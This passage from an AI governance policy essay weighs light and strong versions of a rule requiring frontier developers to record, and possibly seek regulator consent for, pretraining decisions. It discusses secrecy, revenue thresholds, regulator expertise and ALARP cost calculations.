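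The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would keep an advanced AI system off the market until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the programme and examine training data and weights, but apparently only once there was a system to test. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides' office describes, would have CAISI track how AI systems develop their successors. It could gather records about internal use, but monitoring alone would not stop anything. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

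The White House may get outside reviewers into companies before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could start asking for decision records in January if their contracts gave them enough access.

### Speed, secrecy and smaller developers

A decision record is good evidence of what an AI developer believed on the day it committed itself, although developers change their plans so often that the record may soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification, says in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", and he prefers a competitive market of verifiers to fixed rules. But the minimum rule leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, so Congress would not have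 to amend it whenever someone invented a better filter.

Speed is a bigger problem for the strong version. Marin, the open research project, extended its training run in unplanned ways, and a company that needed consent for every such change might spend half the run waiting. The regulator could instead approve a range, such as 10 to 15 trillion tokens with the same filters, and require a new application only if the company went outside it. Developers would ask for very wide ranges, and the regulator would have to refuse some of them.

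Secrets could leak from a full record. Under the light version, developers would largely avoid this by depositing hashes and short summaries. For inspections, the July version of the FRONTIER Act lets a developer require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. A regulator deciding on consent would have to read the details of every major training run before the run started. If the regulator kept copies, one office would hold the plans of all the leading developers and become a target for foreign spies. Reading on site would reduce that danger but slow the review.

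Record-keeping would burden smaller developers more, since the same form takes up a larger share of a small team's time. Lawmakers can exempt most of them. Under the July version, a "large" developer has over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. The threshold for "very large" is $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Rep. Obernolte's office says tying duties to large investments will let smaller innovators get on with building technology. A company about to spend £200m on pretraining can spare a few weeks of staff time to write down its options, but waiting a month for consent could be a serious problem if it is running out of money.

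Exemptions can also miss dangerous models. The Under Secretary could raise the July version's thresholds but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, a developer could build a dangerous model without spending enough to fall under the stricter duties. A records rule should let the regulator raise or lower its thresholds.

### Who could judge the options, and with what numbers?

A regulator can refuse consent sensibly only if it understands the choice. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) observes that a proposed system of government checks would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier labs, the institute thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each lab made three decisions a year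 that needed consent, the regulator would have only 15 cases, but each would be difficult.

An AI regulator would have very little of the relevant good practice that ONR can rely on. For now, this is a decisive objection to a strong version in which officials decide whether the developer picked the best option. They would probably either approve whatever a confident company told them or block runs for poor reasons. It is a much weaker objection to the light version, because comparing a record with old drafts takes patience more than knowledge of neural networks. After a few years, the deposited records would also show which filters and architectures developers had tried and why they rejected them. A regulator could use that information to write guidance on good practice.

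Quantifying the risk is another obstacle. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem, but infinite severity also breaks ALARP's gross disproportion test. Any measure that reduced the risk would be justified whatever it cost, including not building the model.

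Giving the harm a finite value avoids this, but the answer is then guesswork. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and the disproportion factor is 10.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Harm prevented | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £1bn | £10bn |
| 1 in 1 million | £10m | £100m |
| 1 in 1 billion | £10,000 | £100,000 |

The £8m data filter from the earlier example is required in the first two rows but not in the third. Nobody can say with confidence which row is right, so a regulator that refused consent based on this calculation would be relying on a guess. Gross disproportion therefore can't support the strong version for catastrophic risks, at least until developers have better estimates.

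The calculation can still make a record more informative. With these figures, the filter is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 12.5 million. A company that rejected the filter would have to state that it expected a smaller reduction, and explain why. That claim may be true, but it is much easier to challenge than "the cost was disproportionate". Some choices need no estimate. If two filters cost the same and one removes more of the dangerous knowledge with no other drawback, the company should use that one.

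So only the weaker form of consent, where the regulator checks that the record is complete, could withstand both objections. Even then, the regulator would need enough expertise to notice that an obvious option was missing.

### When the real decision moves earlier

Any rule that takes effect when pretraining starts gives a company a reason to decide before then and have a team write the options study after the decision. Both versions of the requirement have this problem. The strong version may make it worse, because a company that needs permission has more to gain from presenting a polished case.

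Part of the problem is the legal definition of a frontier developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines one as an organisation that has trained or started training a frontier model. A newcomer would therefore come under the law only after its first large run had begun, when its initial data had already been chosen. A records rule would have to cover anyone planning such a run, as the EU's notification duty does.

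Decisions can also end up outside the recorded process without anyone intending to avoid a rule. A team may copy the filter from its last model because nobody thinks to question it. If AI agents run the experiments and choose the mix of data, people may never meet to weigh the options. The agents' logs could be detailed, but the manager who signs the record might not know why the agents made the choice. An AI system can also write a persuasive options study in minutes, so inspectors should give more weight to dated test results than to a well-written explanation.

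A rule could require developers to list their existing commitments before pretraining: hardware contracts, data already prepared, any filters carried over from earlier models and any release date promised to investors. Evaluators who work inside the company could check the list against what they see and hear. Requiring a record of every early conversation would be unworkable, and people would talk elsewhere.
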